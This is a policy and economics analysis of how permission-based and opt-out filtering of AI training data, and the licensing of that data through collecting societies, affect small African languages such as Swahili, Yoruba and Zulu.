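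These tools do little to establish title, which may be the most expensive part of F in Africa. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point out that a buyer cannot tell by looking at data whether the seller has the right to sell it. An agent can agree a price with a Kampala publisher in seconds, but it cannot find a lost contract from 1985. Even recent, well-intentioned projects have gaps in their legal documentation. *Copyright Compliance and Licensing Patterns in African NLP Datasets* cited such gaps when it scored African language-technology projects for legal risk on a scale from 0 to 8 and put most of them in the medium-to-high range.

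Buyers also have trouble judging quality before they pay, because a buyer who has seen all the data can copy it. This is worse when nobody at the developer reads the language, because the developer would have to hire a speaker to check the text, which raises F further.

A company might also sign deals that lose money if they help it enter a market or improve its reputation. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to fund four local American newsrooms as part of its deal with the news company Axios, Digiday reported. A company might do something similar in Lagos to win over the Nigerian government or calm a regulator. But such deals would probably go to the most prominent publisher. Chinnappa, an industry specialist, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI appears to sign one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher. In Nigeria or Kenya, that would almost certainly be an English-language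 newspaper, so the deal would teach the model more about the country without adding much text in Hausa or Luo.

### What economists find about paying for training data

Economic papers on this question mostly cover how payment affects creators, consumers and AI companies in general. The papers' assumptions matter a great deal for small languages.

Gans (2026), in *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, assumes that a company training a large model uses too much content to negotiate with copyright holders. In the model above, this means F is too high for everyone. He weighs the harm to the original creators against the importance of their content for training. Full copyright does better in some conditions and no copyright in others, but a rule like fair use, which a court applies after the event, can do better on average than either.

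The advantage of such a rule depends on cases reaching court. Where owners cannot sue, a rule applied after the event has the same effect as no copyright. Gans's result is therefore more convincing for American publishers than for Ugandan ones.

Gans treats small models differently. In an interview with the Rotman School of Management, he said that a company using a limited amount of specific content can negotiate with the content's owners, and that copyright protection then works well because it rewards creators and improves the training data. A Nigerian start-up building a Hausa assistant from three newspapers would be in this position, but OpenAI would not, because the same newspapers would be a tiny part of its corpus. A permission rule might suit the start-up and the newspapers and still lead OpenAI to leave them out of its training data.

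Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, study what happens after creators and an AI company find each other. They model a platform, similar to a stock photography site, with two creators whose work differs in quality. Consumers can buy a creator's work or pay to generate something with an AI that the platform has trained on both creators' work. A creator who leaves the platform takes her training data with her.

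When the platform doesn't pay creators for training, the weaker creator stays only if she sells enough of her own work to cover her costs. The platform needs her data, so it keeps the price of creators' work low enough for her to find buyers. When the platform has to share its AI revenue with her, that income is enough to keep her, so the platform no longer needs to protect her sales. It raises the price of creators' work, her customers switch to the AI, and she only supplies data. The AI's quality and price are the same in both cases.

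Both creators earn more under compensation and total welfare rises, but consumers are worse off because they pay higher prices. The result weakens if generating something with the AI takes a lot of effort, since consumers then go back to the creators. If the platform pays according to how much each creator's data improves the AI, a creator whose data adds little may earn too little to stay. A newspaper in a small language could easily be in that position on a platform whose customers mostly want English.

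The paper may describe the future of a large publisher fairly well, but it assumes away the obstacles that small sources face. In the paper's model, the platform already has a contract with every creator, so F is zero, and the platform loses a creator's data when she leaves. A Hausa newspaper whose pages are already in a web crawl has no contract with the developer and cannot take its text back.

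## What happens to small languages when training text is filtered by permission?

No large country requires developers to license everything they train on, so nobody has measured how such a rule affects model performance in Hausa or Zulu. Researchers have, however, filtered training text by what its owners allow, in two ways. An opt-out filter removes text whose owners have objected to AI training. A permission filter keeps only public-domain text and text that its owners already let anyone reuse, usually under an open licence.

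Most website owners state no position on AI training, and an opt-out filter keeps their text while a permission filter removes it. Suppose a language has 100 websites, of which 10 block AI crawlers, 5 carry an open licence and 85 state no position. The opt-out filter keeps 90 sites and the permission filter keeps 5.

An opt-out filter resembles the European Union's current rule, while a permission filter resembles a licensing regime in which developers buy no licences. The permission filter therefore removes roughly the most text that such a regime could, since any licences developers bought would restore some of it.

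### Removing text whose owners objected

The best evidence on opt-outs across many languages comes from Apertus, a pair of models that Swiss universities and Switzerland's national supercomputing centre released in 2025. The larger model has 70 billion parameters (the internal settings that training adjusts) and was trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025, *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*).

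Common Crawl obeys a website's robots.txt file on the day it copies a page. If a newspaper began blocking crawlers in 2024, its pages from 2015 are still in the older copies. The Apertus team therefore applied the blocks retroactively. They ranked websites by how much text each contributed to FineWeb and FineWeb2, and took the top million English sites and the top million in other languages. They fetched each site's robots.txt file in January 2025. If the file blocked any of a dozen or so AI crawlers, including those of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Common Crawl, they deleted the blocked pages from every crawl between 2013 and 2024. If they could find no file, they kept the site.

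English lost about 8% of its tokens in the filtering, and the other languages together lost about 4%. The appendix lists FineWeb2 at 47 trillion tokens before filtering and 45 trillion after. Both numbers are probably ten times too high, though this doesn't change the proportion lost. FineWeb2 has about 4.6 billion documents, so 47 trillion tokens would mean about 10,000 per document, and the counts for HPLT 3.0 imply a total of about 4.8 trillion.

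Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that the multilingual losses fell mainly on high-resource European languages, but they publish no figures for individual languages. Part of the pattern may come from the method, because the team checked robots.txt files only for the top million sites and kept the rest unchecked. A Yoruba news site was ranked against sites in Russian, German and Japanese. If the top million sites held all the text in FineWeb2, they would average about 4.7 million tokens each, more than twice the Luo text in the whole collection. The cut-off must be far below that average, so the list probably included a large Swahili newspaper, but it left out many small sites.

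Even if filtering removed no text in small languages, their share of the training data would grow very little. If all the Yoruba text in FineWeb2 were kept while the whole collection shrank by 4%, Yoruba's share would rise from 0.0019% to 0.0020%.

Another of the team's choices affected small languages much more than opt-outs did. In 20 large languages, they kept only the third of documents that software rated highest, and later in training only the top tenth. They then sampled the other languages at random to keep each language's share of the text the same as on the web. As a result, Swahili seems to have lost about two thirds of its text at this step, while opt-outs probably removed a few percent at most. Copyright did not require this, and a developer who wanted a better Swahili model could have kept all the Swahili text.

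The size of the loss also depends on which objections a developer honours. The appendix breaks down about 478,000 removed multilingual documents by which crawlers their sites had blocked. This is presumably a sample, since 4% of FineWeb2 would be more than 180 million documents. Sites had blocked OpenAI's crawler for about 75% of the 478,000 documents, Common Crawl's for 50%, Anthropic's for 33% and Huawei's for 4%. A company that obeyed only the blocks against its own crawler would lose less than Apertus did.

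A company that also obeyed written terms of service would lose far more text. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that terms of service restrict crawling for 45% of C4, an older English web corpus, while outright blocks cover only 5%. The Jehovah's Witnesses put their ban on text and data mining in a copyright notice, so a filter that reads only robots.txt files could miss it.

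### What English-language models lose

Some of the same researchers tested whether opt-outs make a model worse. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) defines the data compliance gap as the difference in test performance between a model trained on everything and one trained only on text whose owners have not opted out. The researchers used FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of the English-language dataset FineWeb. Removing the sites that had opted out by January 2025 cut its tokens by 8%.

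They then trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, one from the full dataset and one from the filtered dataset. Across ten standard tests, the unfiltered model averaged 42.5 and the filtered one 42.8. The filtered model's lead comes entirely from Winogrande, a test of working out which of two people or things a pronoun refers to. Without it, the unfiltered model leads 41.4 to 41.1. Both differences are small enough to be noise.

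Models this small are also poorly suited to detecting lost knowledge. On MMLU, a broad exam with four choices per question, both models scored 32.0%, when guessing would give 25%. On CommonsenseQA, which has five choices, both scored about 20%, the same as guessing. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that larger models memorise more, but leave open whether the gap grows with size.

To test what would happen if the whole news industry opted out, they also removed 1,158 news publishers from the filtered dataset, which cut its tokens by roughly another 4%, and trained a third model. It scored 42.6 and did no worse on questions about political claims or about facts that had changed over time, where news articles ought to help most.

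The filtered model did worse on facts from tables and lists, and on false statements written to mislead a model. It also did slightly worse on questions about events in *New York Times* articles, answering 27.5% correctly instead of 28.9%.

The clearest loss was in medicine. The team took a model that had already trained on 1.6 trillion filtered tokens and trained it on another 100 billion, with or without pages from nine health sites that had opted out, among them WebMD, Healthline and JAMA Network. Including these pages raised its score from 61.4 to 63.0 on PubMedQA, a test based on biomedical research papers, and from 44.5 to 46.9 on a set of health and science claims. A model with much less earlier training showed no clear gain. The nine sites held about 10 billion tokens, or 0.2% of the dataset, so a few specialised sources can matter even in English.

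Fan and colleagues think the overall effect was small because websites copy one another, so blocking a crawler from one site doesn't remove the copies on others. In the unfiltered dataset, 0.354% of documents shared a long passage with a *New York Times* article, compared with 0.267% after filtering. The team found a *Times* article reprinted on a personal blog, and an Associated Press report on an unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan that had run on several sites.

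### Does this hold for a language with few outlets?

The English result probably holds less well for small languages, and copying is only part of the reason. The English models trained on 100 billion tokens, roughly 2% of a filtered dataset of about 4.5 trillion. Losing 8% of the dataset changed which pages they saw but not how many. A developer working on Yoruba uses all the available text and repeats it, as the AfriqueLLM team did, so losing 8% of that text leaves the model with 8% less to learn from.

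The tests also measured knowledge and reasoning. There was no need to test whether the filtered model could still write English, because trillions of tokens of ordinary English remained. In a small language, a model also learns vocabulary, spelling and grammar from each source. A multilingual model might learn who won an election from Nigeria's English-language press, but not how a Yoruba newspaper would report the result.

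The BBC is an example of the risk. In a January 2026 check, both its main web addresses blocked every AI crawler tested (Tobitt, 2026, *Eight in ten of world’s biggest news websites now block AI training*). The BBC publishes its Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo, Amharic and Swahili services under one of those addresses, bbc.com, so the block probably covers them too.

Removing the BBC's text would shrink the Yoruba corpus described in *YoNER* by 4.3%, about the same proportion that Apertus lost outside English. Yoruba's share of a multilingual corpus would hardly change, but the model would lose nearly half of its text from Yoruba news sites, and other sites may have few copies to replace it. The BBC, a British broadcaster, presumably set its permissions with its English journalism in mind.

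### Which publishers object

Most African-language publishers have not blocked crawlers, at least in South Africa. *The Protocol Gap: South Africa*, a September 2026 report by three media organisations, examined the robots.txt files of 263 news sites in the country. Davis reports in *‘Extraction without compensation’* that 74.1% of the sites had such a file, but only 30.4%, about 80 sites, explicitly blocked an AI crawler. That share was 29.7% in December 2025, so the increase was about two sites.

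Large publishers do most of the blocking. Smaller outlets, including community papers and vernacular-language publications, mostly remain open to crawlers. The report attributes this partly to a lack of money and technical skill and partly to dependence on Google. A publisher can tell Google not to train its Gemini models on its pages and still appear in search results. But to stay out of the AI summaries at the top of those results, it may also have to give up its ordinary search listings, which a small paper that gets its readers through search can't do without.

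The rate looks very low beside the 79% that Tobitt reports for Britain and the United States, but the samples are different.

| Sample | Date | Share of sites that block at least one AI crawler |
|---|---|---|
| Almost 100 of the biggest UK and US news sites | January 2026 | 79% |
| 263 South African news sites, mostly smaller outlets | May 2026 | 30.4% |
| News sites across Brazil | November 2025 | 7.2% |

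The Brazilian figure comes from an earlier edition of *The Protocol Gap*. Tobitt sampled only the 50 biggest sites in each country and counted only crawlers that collect training data. Including every local paper in Ohio and Yorkshire would probably give a much lower figure, and sampling only South Africa's 50 biggest sites would raise the South African one. Daily Maverick's *SA news sites block AI scrapers at half the rate* has the same problem. It compares the South African figure with 2023 data from the Reuters Institute's *How many news websites block AI crawlers*, which covered only the 15 most widely used online news sources in each country.

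For small languages, differences in crawler blocking among South African publishers matter more than differences between countries. If English-language groups block crawlers and Zulu community papers do not, an opt-out filter removes more English than Zulu and raises Zulu's share of the remaining text. Local-language papers owned by large groups are an exception. Independent Media owns the Zulu daily *Isolezwe*, so a group-wide block would also remove one of the main Zulu newspapers.

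This gain for small languages comes partly from the text of publishers who might have objected if they had known how or could have afforded to, so an open robots.txt file doesn't mean the publisher consented.

The pattern could also change quickly. The share of the biggest UK and US news sites that blocked an AI crawler rose from 58% (61 of 106) in February 2024 to 79% two years later. South Africa's competition regulator now requires AI companies to teach publishers how to use opt-outs, which would raise the blocking rate among small outlets if it works.

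Defaults may have a larger effect than training. Cloudflare, which handles security and traffic for many websites, announced in July 2025 that it would block AI crawlers by default, and a small publisher on its network might never have made a choice about it. *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck, 2026) reports that the newspaper now disallows all bots unless it makes an exception. A site that refuses every crawler it has not approved already requires prior permission, whether or not the law does.

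### Keeping only text whose owners agreed

Three large collections show what remains when developers accept only public-domain and openly licensed text. Langlais and colleagues built Common Corpus, and Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) describe their own collection in *The Common Pile v0.1*. Both papers compare their collections with the third, KL3M.

| Collection | Size | Languages | Accepts Wikipedia's licence? |
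|---|---|---|---|
| Common Corpus | 2.0 trillion tokens | About 48% English, 14% French and 6% German, with smaller amounts of many others; 14% is computer code | Yes |
| Common Pile | 7.6 terabytes | English | Yes |
| KL3M | 1.2 trillion tokens | English, almost all of it government documents | No |

English has enough openly licensed and public domain text to train a useful small model. Kandpal and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the Common Pile, a collection of such text, and both performed about as well as Meta's 2023 Llama models of the same size. No comparable collection exists for any African language.

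Common Corpus is the only one of the three that tries to cover many languages. Langlais and colleagues list its 50 largest languages by token count, and none is indigenous to sub-Saharan Africa. The fiftieth is Basque, with 349 million tokens, so Swahili, Hausa and Yoruba must each have fewer. Latin has 36 billion. Maltese, with about half a million speakers, has 3.6 billion, largely because the European Union publishes its laws in Maltese.

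The choice of sources explains most of this. The team took old books and newspapers only from libraries and archives in the United States and the European Union. When it could not identify an author, it generally kept only works from before 1884. Most printed text in African languages is later than that, although the Yoruba newspaper *Iwe Irohin* dates from 1859. The team also applied the usual European copyright term of 70 years after the author's death. South African law protects books for only 50 years after death, so a collection made there could include more.

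Some of the text in small languages is not ordinary prose. Common Corpus includes facts from the database Wikidata, written as phrases such as "Franz Liszt country of citizenship Kingdom of Hungary" in some 300 languages. A set of EU documents includes some Tigrinya, probably because the EU translates notices for asylum seekers.

A permission filter also discards text whose owners did agree, because somebody has to check that they did. Kandpal and colleagues searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for pages with a Creative Commons marker, which shows that the owner lets others reuse a work on stated terms. On many of those pages, the licence covered a photograph but not the article. The team therefore checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand and kept those where the licence covered everything. The same procedure in Yoruba or Swahili would lose every smaller site with a genuine open licence unless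 somebody who reads the language checked it. Langlais and colleagues had similar trouble with licence markers and left openly licensed pages from web archives for future work.

### How much Swahili and Yoruba would survive

Common Corpus gives only a loose upper limit of 349 million tokens for Swahili. That is a third of the Swahili in FineWeb2, though the two collections count tokens with different software. For Yoruba, the limit is higher than the amount of crawled text, so it is uninformative.

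Wikipedia gives a better estimate because it is probably the largest openly licensed source in both languages. It supplied about 3% of the *YoNER* corpus. Swahili Wikipedia has roughly 100,000 articles, most of them short. If they average 150 words, they total about 15 million words, or 2.6% of the Swahili words in FineWeb2.

| Language | Crawled text | Openly licensed or public-domain text | Ratio |
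|---|---|---|---|
| Welsh | 523 million words | 192 million words (Common Corpus) | 37% |
| English | 11.5 trillion words | 635 billion words (Common Corpus) | 5.5% |
| Yoruba | 347 megabytes | 11 megabytes (Wikipedia only) | 3% |
| Swahili | 570 million words | About 15 million words (Wikipedia only) | 3% |

The Welsh and English figures include library books and official documents that no crawler had collected. Langlais and colleagues found that less than 2% of pages from FineWeb's 1,000 largest sites overlapped with their corpus. The two African figures come from one source each, so a thorough search would raise them. A nineteenth-century Yoruba Bible translation is in the public domain and would add perhaps 4 or 5 megabytes. Common Corpus does not list the Voice of America as a source, though this US government broadcaster has published news in Hausa, Amharic, Swahili and several other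 African languages, and American copyright does not cover the government's own writing.

With additions like these, the surviving share might reach 5% or 10%. A stricter rule would lower it. KL3M rejects Wikipedia's licence because of the licence's rule on sharing adapted versions. If a court or regulator took the same view of AI training, little Yoruba text would remain except old scripture.

A permission filter keeps a far larger share of Welsh text than of English text, so a small language does not necessarily fare badly under one. Public bodies publish in Welsh, libraries have digitised old Welsh newspapers, and the Welsh Wikipedia is active. Most African languages lack at least two of these sources.

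### Repetition protects large languages

A simple calculation can compare the two filters. Suppose several websites carry the same fact, and the fact stays in the corpus as long as at least one of those sites does. For the opt-out filter, assume each site has a 30% probability of opting out, roughly the South African rate. For the permission filter, assume each site has a 3% probability of having an open licence, roughly the share of Swahili and Yoruba text that survives.

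| Sites that carry the fact | Chance that it survives an opt-out filter | Chance that it survives a permission filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 3% |
| 3 | 97% | 9% |
| 20 | Nearly 100% | 46% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 95% |

A newspaper group usually sets one policy for all its titles, so real sites do not decide independently, and a fact with several copies is somewhat less likely to survive filtering than the table shows. The difference between the columns is still large. Three copies are nearly enough to keep a fact through an opt-out filter, but a permission filter requires something like a hundred, which is common for English news and rare for anything in Luo.

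Opt-outs have so far removed more English than other text, and more text from large European languages than from small ones, so they tend to raise a small language's share of a corpus slightly. This holds only while small publishers object less often than large ones and no single owner, such as the BBC, supplies much of the language's text.

A permission filter would shrink the English text to about 5.5% of its crawled size and the Swahili text to about 3%. The web crawls contain some 20,000 English words for every Swahili word, and the permitted text would contain about 42,000. The exact ratio depends on a guess about the length of Wikipedia articles, but the filter would remove most of the Swahili text on any plausible guess. Negotiated licences, which mostly cover large languages, would probably widen the gap.

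## Who collects the money when rights are licensed?

A developer that licenses text pays whoever can sign the contract, who is often not the person who wrote or spoke the words. Critics of licensing therefore expect publishers, collecting societies and data companies to capture most of the money. An intermediary captures value when it keeps more than it spends on its services and the people it represents can't check its accounts or take their work elsewhere. Taking a cut is not in itself capture, since somebody has to find the owners and negotiate.

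### The path of a payment

Suppose an AI company pays $10,000 to train on a Zulu novel, and the money passes through a collecting society. The Southern African Music Rights Organisation (SAMRO), which collects fees for songwriters when others use their music, says its running costs were 22.9% of its income in 2024. If the society handling the novel spent the same share, it would have about $7,700 left.

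It then has to pay the right person. In 2024, SAMRO distributed R429.2 million, equal to 63% of its R683.8 million licence revenue. At that rate, about $6,300 of the $10,000 would reach rights holders within the year. If the publisher is the rights holder and splits it equally with the novelist, as in HarperCollins's deal with Microsoft, the novelist would receive a little over $3,100.

A writer could easily receive nothing when her work is licensed. Her publisher may have closed, or her contract may not mention AI, in which case the publisher could keep the whole fee or turn out to have had no right to license the work. A South African newspaper that licensed its archive could likewise collect money for rights that belong to its reporters. Payment for scripture in many small languages would go to a religious publisher abroad.

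Dividing the fee is also harder for AI training than for music. A music society can use radio logs to see which songs stations played. A trained model contains no record of how much each text contributed to an answer, so a society would need a cruder rule, such as payment per word. If all of South Africa's newspapers pooled their archives and split the fee that way, the English-language ones would probably receive most of it. But a developer that already has trillions of English words might value the Zulu text far more than the English.

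### Kenya's collecting societies

Kenya has had three main music societies: MCSK for composers and music publishers, KAMP for record producers and PRISK (now PAVRISK) for performers. The Kenya Copyright Board, a state corporation, licenses and supervises them. A society must set aside 70% of what it collects for rights holders and may spend 30% on administration.

Two forensic audits found serious failures. The board commissioned the first, which covered 2017 to 2019. Music In Africa's *Damning audit points to fraud at Kenyan CMOs* reported that the auditors concluded all three societies were at serious risk of misappropriating funds, and listed negligence and diverted royalties among the problems. George (2020), in *Fraud at the center of royalty collections, KECOBO says*, reported that the societies had not satisfactorily accounted for the artists' money.

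The second audit covered KAMP and PRISK from 2020 to 2022. Mwananchi reported that the auditors compared the licence fees the two societies collected with the royalties they distributed, and found that artists were still owed Sh158 million (about $1.1 million). The auditors also described a tender that was inflated by Sh69 million and went to a firm that had failed the evaluation, and board allowances far larger than the royalties paid to members. According to Music In Africa's *Kenya*, KAMP complained that the press had ignored its reply to the regulator.

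The Kenya Copyright Board has struggled to fix this. It deregistered all three societies for exceeding the limit on administrative costs and diverting royalties into an undeclared account, according to The Standard's *Kenya Copyright Board deregisters KAMP, PRISK and MCSK*. But all three held licences again by 2023. Murimi (2024) reported in *Controversy as MCSK fails to account for KES 56 million in royalties* that they collected a total of KES 249 million that year and that the board accused MCSK of declaring less than it had received.

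The board then licensed a single society. The Copyright Tribunal criticised that decision and sent the applications of KAMP, PAVRISK and MCSK back for reconsideration, according to The Standard's *Royalty fight rages on*. During the dispute, the board had asked KAMP to clarify what it meant by a "member", according to the tribunal's judgment (Kenya Law, 2024). A developer would need that definition too, because a society can only license works whose owners have authorised it to.

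In October 2025 the Kenya Copyright Board considered six applications and licensed only KAMP and PAVRISK, for one year. The conditions in its *KECOBO Board of Directors' Resolution on Collective Management Organizations (CMOs) Licensing* (2025) included a verifiable list of members, their works and the society's authority to manage them. The societies also had to use a trust account that automatically set aside the artists' 70%.

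KAMP had seemed to be improving. *KAMP distributes Sh4.9 million royalties* (Ntoyai, 2025) reports that KAMP paid members Sh4.9 million in August 2025 for May and June, the first payout in Kenya's history to meet the 70:30 split. That implies collections of about Sh7 million ($54,000) for the two months. The 30% for administration would be about $16,000, less than the $20,000 assumed in the earlier example for clearing the rights to one source. A text society of this size could not afford to trace many lost contracts.

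On 1 July 2026 the board suspended KAMP's licence for three months, alleging embezzlement. KAMP denies any wrongdoing and says it first learned of the allegation from the public notice and never got a fair hearing, according to Citizen Digital's *KAMP denies embezzlement claims after KECOBO suspends operating license* (2026). The board let PAVRISK collect in KAMP's place but ordered it to keep the money in a separate account and distribute none of it until further notice, according to Capital FM's *PAVRISK takes over KAMP royalty collections after suspension* (2026). The order protected the money from misuse but also stopped payments to producers who had not been accused of wrongdoing.

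KAMP objected to a joint collection scheme that gave it only four fee categories and another society 20. Each category carried a proposed administrative charge of 30%, so a society would earn more by controlling more categories, even if its members were no better off.

Omelo reports in *Lobby distributes Sh43.6 million in royalties to creatives* that one Kenyan society raised its annual payout from Sh24 million to Sh43.6 million. Still, the audits and repeated licence disputes make Kenya the strongest evidence for capture. Nigeria has had licence disputes too. Its Copyright Commission suspended the music society COSON in 2018 during a fight over the society's leadership.

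### South Africa's music society

SAMRO is much larger and pays out more reliably. It reported R769.3 million in licence revenue and R485 million in payments to members for the year to June 2026, according to Bizcommunity's *R769m in licensing revenue, R485m paid to members*.

| Society and financial year | Revenue | For rights holders | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAMRO, 2024 | R683.8 million | R429.2 million | 63% |
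| SAMRO, 2026 | R769.3 million | R485 million | 63% |
| APRA AMCOS, 2025 | A$787.9 million | A$683.4 million | 87% |

The table probably makes SAMRO look worse than it is. The Australasian figure is "net distributable revenue", roughly what remains after costs, while SAMRO's is what it paid out during the year. SAMRO had about 77% left after costs in 2024, so higher costs explain perhaps ten points of the gap. The rest is money SAMRO had collected but not yet paid. Some delay is normal, because a society has to work out who earned what.

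Some of the money stays unpaid for longer. At the end of the 2024 financial year, SAMRO held R284.9 million for undocumented works, equal to about two thirds of what it distributed that year. The balance had fallen by R5.5 million in twelve months, and at that pace it would take about 50 years to clear. The owners of older novels and newspaper articles are probably harder to trace than songwriters whose music is on the radio, so a society for African-language text could have a larger share of unpaid money.

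### Companies that sell speech and text

Developers can avoid these problems by buying new data from a company that hires people to speak, write or translate. The Australian company Appen recorded telephone speech in Swahili, Zulu, Igbo, Amharic and Luo for an American intelligence agency's research programme. The Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania now distributes the recordings.

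Speakers usually don't own the copyright in their recordings. In South Africa and Kenya, it belongs by default to the person who arranged for the recording to be made, which here is the company collecting the speech data. A speaker who reads sentences from a screen has no copyright in the sentences either. She may have rights over her voice under data protection law, but these let her object to certain uses and do not entitle her to a share of the sales.

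Vendors rarely publish both what they pay speakers and what they charge customers, so outsiders can't measure their margins. The contract matters more than the hourly rate. Suppose, for illustration, that a company pays a speaker $10 for an hour of recorded Hausa, spends $40 on transcription and checking, and sells the recording for $100. The speaker gets 10% of the price, which may be fair if the company risked finding no buyer. If the company sells the same hour to ten developers, it takes in $1,000 and the speaker's share drops to 1%. A contract that gave the speaker part of each later sale would prevent this, and some community projects are trying licences that require buyers to share benefits.

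A licensing requirement would probably send more business to these companies. Clearing rights costs little when one company holds signed agreements from every speaker, and far more for a newspaper archive with hundreds of contributors. A developer might then have plenty of lawful Hausa speech, while the vendors kept most of the money and Hausa newspapers sold nothing.

### South Africa's inquiry into news and AI

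South Africa's Competition Commission spent two years investigating how digital platforms and AI companies affect the news media. It issued its final report on 13 November 2025 (Competition Commission of South Africa, *Publication of the Final Report and Decision*, 2025). The Commission concluded that the South African journalism AI developers had used without payment was probably "a very small fraction of the total training dataset".

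That finding weakens the publishers' position, because a developer loses little by doing without them. The inquiry found that AI companies had little interest in deals with South African publishers because they prefer a handful of large global media groups. It also expected chatbots to favour those groups as sources, so South African publishers could lose readers as well as fees. Bird (2025), who heads a media monitoring organisation that contributed ideas to the inquiry, quotes these findings at length in *Five key takeaways from the Competition Commission report into Big Tech*.

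AI companies must now give South African publishers the same controls over their content that European Union publishers have, including the ability to block AI training. They must also run training sessions twice a year. The inquiry found that small and community outlets often lacked the skills to use such controls, according to Bizcommunity's *MDPMI report released; Google commits R688m to SA media*. Most small outlets still leave their sites open to crawlers.

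The commission recommended that the trade minister let publishers bargain together over AI licences. Competition law normally treats rivals who agree on a price as a cartel, and a "block exemption" would remove that risk. The exemption would not oblige any AI company to negotiate, and the commission did not require payment for training data. Markovitz (2025), in *A Pragmatic Win, Not a Structural Fix*, calls the lack of a payment requirement a structural gap that future legislation would have to fill.

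Google's R688 million, worth about $40 million, is the largest sum that came out of the inquiry. Markovitz breaks down most of it.

| Part of the package | Amount | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Google News Showcase | R355 million over five years | National publishers and the public broadcaster, the SABC |
| AI Innovation Fund | R135 million over three years | Mainstream media |
| Digital News Transformation Fund | R114 million over three years | Small and community publishers |
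| Matching grants linked to that fund | R38 million over two years | Small and community publishers |
| Training | R11.6 million over three years | The whole industry, with support for vernacular languages |

National and mainstream outlets get about 71% of the total. Google had promised the R114 million for small publishers a year earlier, so they gain R38 million plus a share of the training. This is at most 9% of the new money, even though the inquiry named harm to vernacular and community media as a central concern. The average of R138 million a year is less than half of the R300 million to R500 million that the commission's provisional report proposed, according to the Reuters Institute's *South Africa*.

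The Showcase money pays for showing news to readers, not for training on it. Google-owned YouTube will also help the SABC digitise its archive. That could matter more for African languages than the money, because much of the broadcaster's old material in Zulu, Xhosa or Tswana may exist only on tape. The SABC's terms would still determine whether anyone could train on it.

Publishers got even less from the social media company X and from xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. Both appealed against the commission's remedies and settled in November 2026. X's support for publishers shrank from three years to two, and xAI's obligation became a voluntary undertaking to train publishers on Grok's settings and on robots.txt (Mawson, 2026, *X talks its way out of tougher CompCom remedies*). The inquiry had identified four publishers that earned a combined $914.25 from X's revenue-sharing programme, but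 X disputes that these were all the publishers enrolled. The commission has defended the settlement (The Herald, 2026, *Competition Commission defends X media deal*).

### How small publishers fared with Google's fund

The Digital News Transformation Fund is a test of using an intermediary to distribute money to small publishers in the AI era, although it gives grants, not licence fees. Google set up the fund with the Association of Independent Publishers, and the company Tshikululu Social Investments runs it.

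Tshikululu was to receive a fee of about R16 million for running the fund, or 14% of the R114 million. Anton van Zyl, who publishes two weekly newspapers in Limpopo, called the fee "obscene" and said it could cover all the costs of both papers for three years. The association replied that no other organisation had the capacity to run the fund, and that it would renegotiate the fee after the first year. Tshikululu said the fee only recovers its costs. GroundUp's *Small news companies pin their hopes on new Google fund* reports both sides.

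A 14% fee is lower than SAMRO's running costs, and the work is probably expensive. Average turnover among 40 community publishers surveyed was under R250,000 (roughly $14,000) a year. The association's director said some grants would go to publishers that had never received donor funding and would need help with their applications.

Publishers submitted 164 applications for nearly R163 million in the first round, which had R10.7 million to give, according to the Association of Independent Publishers' *Digital News Transformation Fund concludes adjudication for first funding call* (2025). In June 2026 the second round awarded R15.8 million to 22 publishers. The average grant was about R718,000, nearly three times the turnover of a typical community publisher in the survey. The fund now supports publishing in at least nine South African languages, including Sepedi, Xitsonga and Setswana, and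 an internal audit concluded that the first round was fair, according to the Association of Independent Publishers' *Digital News Transformation Fund awards R15.8 million in grants* (2026).

Grants like these may do more for language models than licence fees would, because they pay people to publish new text in languages with very little online. Publishers still earn nothing when a crawler copies that text. According to the Reuters Institute's *South Africa* (2026), it is too early to judge whether the grants will make newspapers sustainable or only delay their decline.

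### The case for pooling

Without an intermediary, many small publishers would have no licensing deal, so there would be no money for anyone to collect. In the earlier example, a newspaper's 2 million tokens were worth $5,000 to a developer, but a licence cost $22,000. Suppose 100 such newspapers join a collecting society. Their 200 million tokens are worth $500,000, and the developer needs only one contract. It pays the $200,000 that the newspapers ask and spends $20,000 on negotiation, so the deal is worthwhile.

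If the society spends $1,000 checking each newspaper's rights, its costs come to $100,000 and each newspaper gets $1,000. The society keeps half the money, but every newspaper is still $1,000 better off than it would be alone. If the society then licenses the same archive to a second developer, keeping half of that payment too would be capture, because most of the checking is already done.

The newspapers could also raise their price. The pool holds more than twice as much text as all the Yoruba in FineWeb2, so a developer that wants the language has few alternatives. If the society doubled the price to $400,000, the developer would still pay $80,000 less than the value of the text. However, a society that represents nearly everyone who writes in a language can keep most of that language out of a model by refusing to sell.

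A pool only helps if the developer expects trouble for using text without permission. If a lawsuit by the society would cost the developer $10 million, it would buy the licence for $220,000 once the chance of a lawsuit passed 2.2%. One newspaper could hardly pay for such a case. Similarly, the Anthropic settlement brought authors and their publishers about $3,000 per book, and few authors would have sued alone for that amount. Danish publishers did organise, but OpenAI still declined to negotiate seriously with them.

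SAMRO's growth is the best African evidence for pooling. Its licence revenue rose from R476.5 million in 2021 to R769.3 million in 2026, and no songwriter could have collected those fees alone from thousands of bars, shops and radio stations. South Africa's inquiry likewise found that individual news outlets were too small to attract licensing deals but could offer significant value together.

### Telling capture from useful pooling

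The share an intermediary keeps is hard to judge without knowing its costs. A society that keeps 40% in its first year while it builds a register may serve its members better than one that keeps 20% for passing on a single large cheque. The trend is more informative. If a society is pooling rights usefully, its costs per dollar should fall as the register fills up, whereas if insiders have captured it, the share stays high or the savings go into their allowances and contracts. The cost ratio of South Africa's SAMRO was its lowest in a decade in 2024, but auditors in Kenya found an inflated tender and board allowances.

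If a collecting society can't find an author, it should publish the work's title, hold the unclaimed fee for a fixed period and then spend it in a way that members have approved. Otherwise it profits from poor records and has little reason to improve them.

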